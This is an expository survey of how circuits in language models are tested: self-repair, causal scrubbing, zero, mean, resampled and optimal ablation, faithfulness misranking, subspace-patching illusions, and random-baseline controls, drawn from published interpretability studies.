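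Researchers call this self-repair, and the backups for GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads are an example. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for it in Pythia-1B, an open language model, on a million tokens of ordinary training text. It compared each head's direct contribution to the output with the change in the output after ablating that head. Other parts of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. If they replace 70% of a head's contribution, a necessity test measures only the remaining 30%.

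Some of this compensation comes from heads that were already active rather than from backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to the two Negative Name Mover Heads. These heads suppress a name that earlier heads have already predicted, so they suppress less when the Name Movers are removed.

Self-repair can also lead to circular validation. If other heads compensate when head A is ablated, a search that ablates one head at a time will discard A, and repeating the ablation will seem to confirm that A is dispensable. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this by finding the Name Movers with path patching, which replaces a head's direct contribution to the output while preventing other heads from reacting.

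### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary circuit test checks which parts matter but not what they do. If a researcher claims that a head detects plural nouns, the test leaves the head's activations alone, so a wrong description gets the same score as a right one. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by an AI safety organisation, tests the description too. The researcher must state which parts matter, what each one computes and which inputs it depends on. The test then replaces everything that the hypothesis implies is interchangeable:

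1. Choose an input.
2. For each part that supposedly matters, pick another input for which the claimed feature has the same value, and use the part's activation on that input.
3. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, use activations from a random input.
4. Do the same for everything that feeds into the important parts, with new inputs each time.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average loss with the original model's.

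Suppose a network takes three numbers and answers "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, and the third is irrelevant. For the input (5, 2, 7), we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The answer should still be "yes". If we had wrongly claimed that A detects odd numbers, we could have used A's activation on an input starting with 1, since 5 and 1 are both odd, and the answer would have changed to "no".

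Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. On a scale where the original model scores 100% and shuffled labels score 0%, a general account of what three heads contribute, plus details for two of them, scored 88%. With details for only the third head, the account scored 84%. With details for all three, it scored 72%, because the more specific claims allowed the test to replace more of the model's activations.

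They also tested a common explanation of how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences. The simple version scored 35%. They raised this to 86% by letting information flow through more pathways, but they used the score to guide the revisions, so the 86% is partly a product of searching for a higher score.

Bad explanations can also pass causal scrubbing. The claim that every part of the model matters for its own unique reason passes trivially, because it allows no replacements. A hypothesis can score too well if it leaves out a part that hinders the model on the chosen inputs. And if two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a unit detects.

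One of the researchers later commented that they didn't really know what percentages like these meant. The researcher proposed searching for explanations that score well, then judging them on a separate task, such as using them to construct inputs that fool the model. The search and the final test would have different objectives.

### Small, readable and possibly wrong

A search that optimises circuits too hard may find ones that are unfaithful to the model, a problem raised in a 2026 forum debate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains models in which most weights are zero, then learns masks that isolate small circuits for particular tasks. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) reproduced the main results on small models trained on children's stories. The circuits were small and looked interpretable, but Drori found several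 signs that they didn't match what the models were doing.

In one test, the circuit had to perform a nonsense task, completing sentences such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95%. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

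The nonsense result depends on the search's objective. Drori's search, like the original, rewarded correct answers to the task, whereas ACDC rewards agreement with the full model, which would presumably not have given these answers.

Another of Drori's findings is a problem for both objectives. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the correct next word is "him", for Leo. The search used only sentences about two people of different genders, so a circuit could do well either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model also gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Of Drori's 100 searches, 77 found circuits that did well on the original sentences, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero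 when the genders matched.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not necessarily the idea of training sparse models. The experiments used zero ablation where the original work used mean ablation, and Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits.

A commenter on the post suggested that the search can exploit parts that cancel each other out. Suppose four parts contribute +3, −2, −1 and +1 to an output of 1. A circuit containing only the last part is perfectly faithful, because the other three add up to zero. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the excluded parts to ablate. It would ablate the +3 and leave the rest, changing the output to −2. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit random noise.

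This wouldn't catch every fault. In the three-edge graph, the circuit B passes whatever the adversary chooses, because restoring A or C hardly changes the output. A completeness test exposes what the circuit leaves out because it removes parts of the circuit itself.

Circuits can also be misleading when the search doesn't optimise the final answer. Cross-layer transcoders are trained substitutes for a model's MLP blocks, designed to have more readable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit was known, that these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. The output is the same, but the explanation leaves out the intermediate steps.

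### Isn't a causal effect what we want?

One defence of the overlap between finding and testing a circuit is that researchers should optimise what they care about. Hanna and colleagues say that faithfulness justifies studying a circuit instead of the full model. If a circuit is by definition the smallest set of edges that reproduces a behaviour, researchers should search for that set and measure how well it reproduces the behaviour. Geiger (2025) describes patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and learned masks within a single theory of causal abstraction, which suggests that finding and testing a causal explanation will always have much in common.

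The defence works if the claim is only that these edges are enough to produce the behaviour when the others are patched. A good score on new prompts is direct evidence for that claim, no matter how the search found the edges.

Faithfulness can also support the stronger claim that the model normally relies on these edges, if no rival circuit scores as well. Suppose we remove the cap from the small graph, so that the output is A + B + 0.02 × C. Patching either A or B now lowers the output by 1, and ACDC returns both edges whatever order it tests them in. With the cap, A and B are rival circuits with the same score, so faithfulness can't show that the model uses both.

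Researchers can look for rival circuits by repeating the search with different random seeds or a different order of edges, then finding prompts on which the resulting circuits give different outputs. Drori's sentences with two people of the same gender were such prompts, and they ruled out many circuits that had passed the original test.

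## Can replacement activations favour the wrong circuit?

When a search returns several rival circuits, researchers usually choose the one with the highest faithfulness score. To calculate this score, they replace the activations of everything outside the circuit, which also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A head in the circuit still does its own computation, but some of its inputs now come from another prompt, an average or zeros. These replacements can affect circuits differently, so the circuit they disrupt least may score higher than the one that best describes the model.

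Suppose a model chooses between two names according to the sign of

s × g + 0.2 × w

Here s is +1 or −1 and identifies the right name, while g is a signal from elsewhere in the model that equals 1 on every prompt in the task. The weak clue w is also +1 or −1 and agrees with s on 70% of prompts. Its effect is too small to change the sign of the output, so the model's answer always follows s. We can compare a circuit that keeps only s with one that keeps only w, assuming that s and w both average zero.

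| Signal kept | Answers matching the model, mean values outside | Answers matching the model, zeros outside |
|---|---|---|
| s | 100% | None, because the output is always 0 |
| w | 70% | 70% |

The test prefers s with mean values and w with zeros. The zeros set g to 0, and s has no effect without g.

The zeros lower the better circuit's score enough to reverse the ranking. As *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* would predict, they don't make the wrong circuit look better than it is.

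### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the tests in seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same test. They then used different settings to retest Wang and colleagues' Mary-and-John circuit, which had originally scored 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
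| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the mean activations | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Ablating a component changes what every later part of the model receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of those parts receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions but tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions, which best matches the description, and found a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did.

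The last row of the table involves only arithmetic. If the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. On a few prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model's margin was close to zero. So a circuit can match the model on average while being far off on many individual prompts.

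Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a written program, so the algorithm is known. One such transformer outputs, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in this model uses the positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves this information intact, and a circuit can omit the edge that carries it. If activations are replaced with zeros instead, the information is lost, so the circuit must include that edge. The position signal corresponds to g in the example above.

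Conmy and colleagues had counted such edges as part of the correct circuit but searched for circuits by resampling, so their algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead counted only the edges needed under resampling. Three search algorithms then recovered the correct circuits perfectly, but the correct answer now depended on the same operation as the search.

They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation. Replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name next, while using means suits one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the name. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore treat a circuit's accuracy under resampling as an upper bound on the accuracy it could reach alone.

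### The replacement that does least damage

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that one replacement is better than the rest for measuring a component's importance. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model, of which only the first shows what the component contributed. **Deletion** removes information about the prompt that the model needed. **Spoofing** inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state it never reached in training.

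Their optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(model with the component set to a, full model)]

where L measures the distance between the two predictions and E is the average over prompts. No closed formula gives a*, so they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Replacing a component's activation with a constant removes all the information the component carried about the prompt. Zero and mean ablation both do this. Resampling from an unrelated prompt amounts to choosing a constant at random, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any loss beyond that minimum must therefore come from spoofing. In the example with s and g, zero ablation makes g look essential. Optimal ablation sets g to 1 and causes no loss, because g carries no information about the prompt.

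Li and Janson applied this to the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling an unrelated prompt, and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. Most of what these three methods measured was therefore spoofing. But the loss from optimal ablation was 88.9% of that from patching from a matching prompt with different names. This patch changes little except the names, so it has less scope to mislead the model.

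For whole circuits, the choice of ablation also affects how good the hand-built ones appear. Under the other ablations, automated searches found circuits for the Mary-and-John task that were smaller than the hand-built one and had 84% to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because the hand-built circuits arguably contain the parts that matter. But researchers found those parts largely by patching, so the comparison is not independent of older ablation methods.

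Optimal ablation corrects necessity tests that exaggerate a component's importance, but it helps less with sufficiency tests. Its replacement constants minimise the same distance that the sufficiency test then measures, so every circuit, including a wrong one, gets its best possible score. A constant can't supply the answer to a particular prompt, but it could hold the rest of the model in a state that favours the circuit and never occurs in normal use.

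### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often a faithfulness score prefers the worse of two circuits. They used four tasks in pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known circuits. For each task, they started with a reference circuit and swapped some of its parts, from a single one up to 75%, for the same number from outside the circuit. Since all the variants are the same size, none can score higher by keeping more of the model.

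Each circuit gets two scores:

- F, its faithfulness, measures how close its predicted probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence. Geng and colleagues calculated F with resampled activations, means and zeros.
- Q, its held-out behaviour, is how often it gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always with resampled activations.

The faithfulness score **misranks** circuits B and W if

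Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Q counts how well a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its right answers, while an average margin can miss whether the circuit reproduces the mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes a hand-built circuit with a faithfulness of 0.956 that reproduces only 15.2% of the full model's errors. For Greater-Than, the task in which GPT-2 small completes the year a war ended, Q instead measures how often the circuit gives a later year than the starting one.

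The table shows the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that each version of F misranked. Docstring is the task of completing a Python function's documentation.

| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, replacing activations with zeros ranked pairs of circuits slightly worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the better-scoring circuit had a Q about 25.5 percentage points lower than the other's. Zeros weren't always the worst choice, though. When Geng and colleagues compared edited Mary-and-John circuits with the original, using means misranked 33.9% of the pairs, while using zeros misranked only 3.9%.

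No search algorithm produced these circuits, so the mistakes come from the evaluation. To see whether they also affect real searches, Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. Edge-SP, the one that is new here, learns a mask over the edges. These are the percentages for the four language-model tasks together:

| Discovery method | Resampled | Mean | Zeros |
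|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Even with resampling, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Most of these mistakes were small. The average difference in Q was between 0.9 and 2.0 points. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point is three answers out of 300. Some misranking would probably occur whatever the replacement value, because F and Q measure different things. A tiny change in probability can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied, and a large change can leave it unchanged.

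The larger problem is that Q also uses resampling, so we should expect Q and F to agree more often when F uses it too. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q with zeros, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zeros and resampling rank the same circuits very differently, but not which ranking is right.

Geng and colleagues give some reasons to trust Q. The ten known circuits matched their models' answers on 97.3% to 100% of held-out prompts, and Q generally fell as the edits replaced more of a reference circuit. But the published Docstring circuit matched the model only 34% of the time, and three of the four discovery methods found circuits that did better on average. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

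### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues blame the misranking on what they call context distortion, the change in the inputs that a circuit's parts receive. They tested this explanation on 100 misranked pairs, half of them from tests with resampling. They chose pairs in which the circuits differed by at least 0.5 points in Q and the mistake also appeared on held-out prompts. Then they did the following:

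1. Choose some of the connections outside the circuits at random.
2. Give those connections the activations they have when the full model runs on the same prompt, and leave the other replacements as they were.
3. Check whether F now prefers the better circuit.
4. If it does, check that restoring the same connections also works on the held-out prompts.

They made up to 50 attempts per pair, ten at each of five levels of restoration. Restoring connections corrected the ranking for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from tests with resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. These were typically all the excluded inputs to a single part of the model.

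The circuits didn't change, so the replaced signals affected the ranking. Resampling can have the same problem, since an activation that is natural in its own prompt can still disrupt a circuit running on another. But 50 attempts give a search many chances to succeed, so to judge how impressive 96 is, we would also need to know how often the same search could turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it would never have computed, which is why Geng and colleagues offer this as a diagnosis and not as a better score.

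### Thousands of reasonable settings

The replacement value is only one of the choices a researcher makes. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried to cover all the reasonable combinations for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The preregistered study varied the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the required score, the prompt format and the random seed, using only settings from published code. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 of the 18,480 planned combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that reached the required score.

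A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement like those a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Each statement described which layers the circuit mainly used and roughly how large it was. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, described a widely distributed mechanism in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, described a sparse mechanism in the late layers.

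Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. Using the same ablation would have reduced this rate only to 70.1%, and using the same metric to 59.4%. Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. Among circuits with the same number of edges, the statements differed about the layers 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

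Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can do the same thing, so one could object that the statements might describe one mechanism in different ways. Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right and found that agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

This answers the objection for the circuits in the study, but many of those circuits are poor explanations. About a third had only ten of the model's 32,491 edges, and circuits of that size were right on only about half the prompts. Just over half of the 7,561 circuits came from a necessity metric, comprehensiveness, which rejected almost nothing. A careful analyst would probably not report a ten-edge circuit that fails so often, so 73.2% may overstate the disagreement among explanations that people would use. On the other hand, the software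 couldn't perform optimal ablation, so the study left out at least one reasonable choice. It also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but hasn't run it yet.

### Patching a single direction

The replacements described so far swap the whole output of a component or edge. Researchers also patch a single direction in a layer's activations, because models often seem to represent a feature as a direction rather than as one neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training it until patching along it changes the model's output in the way the researcher predicted.

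Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can succeed through a route that the model never uses. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input affects the output through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. h₂ would affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. To patch along a direction v of length 1, we measure how far the activations for the two inputs extend along v. We subtract the measurement for the activation we are changing from the other, multiply the difference by v, and add the result to the activation we are changing. The table shows the results of patching from x = 5 into x = 1.

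| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along h₁ and h₂ equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. In the last row, the direction mixes h₁ with h₂, so the difference in h₁ carries over into h₂ and activates it. A researcher who saw only the outputs could conclude that the network stores x in the combination of h₁ and h₂.

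Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. In the Mary-and-John task, the model keeps track of which of the two names came first. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes this information in an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant. To check the result, they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, and did the same with a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The percentages measure how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

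| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on activity that isn't passed to the rest of the model, and patching the entire block had no such effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues had already tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so fresh data would not have exposed the problem. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

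### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, say that these results are facts about how networks represent information and that calling them illusions is a mistake. They apply the same check to h₃, the direction in the toy network that everyone agrees is genuine. After they remove the part that can't affect the output, the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so h₃ would count as an illusion under this check.

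This result depends on whether the remaining part is stretched back to length 1, as it is in Makelov and colleagues' code but not in Wu and colleagues' calculation. With stretching, the patch moves the output all the way to 5, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that stretching would make the apparent illusion larger. But the misleading direction then passes the check too. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction matters, and both shortened directions point along it. Without stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one does. Either way, the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, though an MLP block has many more directions that affect its output.

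Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that removes nearly half the model's preference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way may only make the model return one answer.

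The patch in the toy network shows that changing the mixed direction can control the output. But h₂ is never active on a normal input, so the patch doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

### Looking for hidden pathways

Patching can easily create activations that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple case in which all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. The patched activation is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also turn on pathways that are normally inactive.

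In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often this happens by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, but a patch that produces unusual activations can switch them on. Liu and Chen could tell whether a patch's success had depended on these pathways by turning them off and repeating the patch.

DAS was very good at finding the planted pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", for three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successful patches got most of their effect through the planted pathway. Measuring how far patched activations were from natural ones didn't help identify these patches, because on this task they tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful patches were.

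Liu and Chen used a different check to look for hidden pathways in ordinary models. They forced every later neuron to stay within the range it has on normal prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, DAS still sometimes succeeded at subject–verb agreement when Liu and Chen prevented it from using the directions that seemed to carry the genuine signal, and about 30% of those successes depended on neurons outside their normal range.

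Given the low figures, the problem seems to be rare in ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, but the check can miss some cases. It was unreliable in the larger models when every neuron in a planted pathway stayed within its normal range and only their combination was unusual.

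## What does it show to beat a random baseline?

Ablating almost any part of a network does some damage, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. Researchers therefore ablate a matched random control in the same way. This is a randomly chosen set of parts with the same size and make-up as the tested set. If ablating the tested set does much more damage, we can reject the idea that removing any set of that many parts would have done as much.

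Beating a random control doesn't rule out an artefact that the method and the test share. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads is specific to copying, but five of them carry a constant signal that later layers need on every input. Zeroing any of the five lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.4 nats, and zeroing any other head has no effect. A search for the heads that do the most damage when zeroed will pick these five. They will beat practically any random control, because all the other sets of five heads, about 481 million of them, do less damage. This would show that the five heads are unusual, but not that they copy anything.

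Mean ablation would expose this mistake because it preserves the constant signal. It wouldn't help if the five heads instead passed on a varying signal that every task needs, such as which word the model has just read.

### What should the random set have in common with the chosen one?

The simplest control ablates the same number of parts, chosen at random. This can be too easy to beat, because an MLP block usually matters more than an attention head, and damage in an early layer can affect every later one. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) therefore picks as many random heads from each layer as there are chosen heads in it, with no overlap between the two sets. It also ablates every head in those layers to get an upper bound on the damage. If the chosen heads are the important ones, ablating them should do nearly as much damage as ablating all the heads in those layers.

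Matching by layer can also make the control too hard to beat. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that in some models with about a billion parameters, removing any five heads from layer 0 is destructive, so heads chosen from that layer can hardly stand out from their neighbours, even if they matter. A layer-matched control can test whether the chosen heads perform a computation that their neighbours don't. It can't test whether the computation happens in layer 0, because matching removes the difference between layers that the researcher wants to measure.

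The arrangement of the parts matters too, as it did for images, where a random block did far more damage than scattered random pixels. In a circuit, randomly chosen edges mostly form fragments that don't lead from the input to the output, so they carry little information. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoid this by adding paths from random walks between the input and the output until the random circuit is large enough.

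Researchers must also decide whether the random sets may include the chosen parts. Shi and colleagues tried both options on four circuits. Ablating each circuit did significantly more damage than ablating random sets from the rest of the model. When the random sets could come from anywhere, this was no longer true of the circuit for completing Python documentation.

### How many random sets?

Let B be the number of random sets and k the number that do at least as much damage as the chosen set. The Monte Carlo p-value is

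p = (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the chosen set as one more draw. If it were an ordinary random set, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the B + 1 sets. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims*, none of 1,000 random sets matched the effect of the five chosen heads, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The test of whether those heads matter specifically for copying gave p = 0.078, which means that 77 of the 1,000 random sets had at least as large a difference between tasks.

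With five random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, and with ten it is 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends five or more when the random sets do a lot of damage, and says one is enough when they do little. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* uses ten. Five or ten sets give a rough idea of how much random sets vary, but they are too few to give a significant result by this formula.

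The latter paper reports its results as ratios instead. In one case, the chosen heads had 34 times the effect of the random ones, whose average effect was −0.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5.1. This implies an effect of about 17 points for the chosen heads, roughly three standard deviations from the random average, which is fairly convincing. But the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the random average. If that average had been −0.1, the ratio would have been about 170. In another case the random heads had no measurable effect, and the paper calls the ratio effectively infinite.

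### An easy test to pass

Random edge sets of the same size can be very easy to beat. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compared them with the discovered circuit in four models, at the size where the circuit first reached 85% faithfulness. The random sets scored 85.6 to 93.5 points lower, so they recovered almost nothing.

We should expect random circuits to do this badly. If a behaviour requires ten particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge independently with a 5% chance, the chance that it has all ten is about 1 in 10 trillion. A circuit that gets the right answers through a shortcut, like many of those in Drori's searches, would also beat every random circuit.

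A random baseline also doesn't help much in choosing between good circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their copying circuits with matched random edge sets, but many of the circuits had different edges and worked about equally well, so the comparison can't single out one of them.

For a harder comparison, the animacy study removed the 20 highest-ranked edges of the discovered circuit from the model's graph and searched for a new circuit in the rest. In GPT-2, the best new circuit of any size had a faithfulness of only 0.024. This is good evidence against a rival circuit that avoids all 20 edges, but it doesn't rule out one that uses some of them. The search would also fail if the 20 edges included a connection that every task needs.

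### Using another task's circuit as the control

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested directly for damage that isn't specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, they studied five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. They found circuits as follows:

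1. Score every component on each of 1,000 examples, using either EAP-IG or RelP, which replaces the gradient with a layer-wise relevance propagation signal.
2. For each example, keep the top 10% of components.
3. Put a component in the task's circuit if it appears in at least half of these lists.
4. Zero the whole circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.

Their "capacity-conserved" control is a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of components of each type. They define

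necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

If a model gets 90% of the answers right, 70% after losing the control set and 25% after losing the circuit, the necessity is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.90, or 0.5. Average necessity was 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits and 0.11 for RelP's. Necessity was clearly positive for every task except Boolean logic.

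A random control with exactly the same mix of MLP blocks and attention heads as the circuit may not have been possible in every model. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, but EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. A circuit of 20 components would leave only six or seven MLP blocks outside it, too few for a matched control. If attention heads filled the remaining places, part of the circuit's lead over the control would show only that MLP blocks matter more than heads.

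Next, Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap for task A is

(drop in accuracy on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without each other task's circuit)

Each comparison stays within one task, unlike Huang's comparison of copying with addition.

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons instead of whole components. In the table, "consistency" is the median share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

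| Parts of the circuit | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Whole components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When the circuits consisted of whole components, removing another task's circuit hurt a task nearly as much as removing its own. EAP-IG's circuits beat the random control by much more than RelP's did, yet they were less specific. Zero ablation doesn't explain the lack of specificity, because with mean ablation the gaps between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's were still only 1.6 and 6.9 points.

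On average, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23%. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the token that marks the start of the text, whatever the task.

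Neuron circuits were much more specific, except on the Mary-and-John task, where removing the circuit didn't change accuracy. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next, so these circuits don't describe a stable mechanism for the task. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into more readable parts, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

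Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that belonged to only one. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components damaged other tasks at least as much as the task they belonged to. The exception was addition, where removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on that task and 25% on the others.

A small gap doesn't prove a circuit is wrong. Li and Subramani point out that models may reuse the same machinery for many tasks, in which case the shared components deserve study. The gap can also be small because both ablations remove almost all of the model's accuracy. But if a circuit has no specificity, we have little reason to say we have found how a model adds numbers, even if the circuit easily beats a random set.

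### When random heads do more damage

Some explanations fail even the easy test. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Biologists hope that its attention heads reveal which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs. The task was to predict which genes change activity when an experimenter suppresses one gene. Predictions were scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

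| Heads ablated | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Ablating top-ranked heads never caused a statistically significant drop, but ablating 20 random heads did. Ablating the top-ranked heads changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as ablating random heads, so the lack of a significant drop wasn't because the ablations were too weak. A head's match with known biology therefore didn't indicate that it helped with these predictions.

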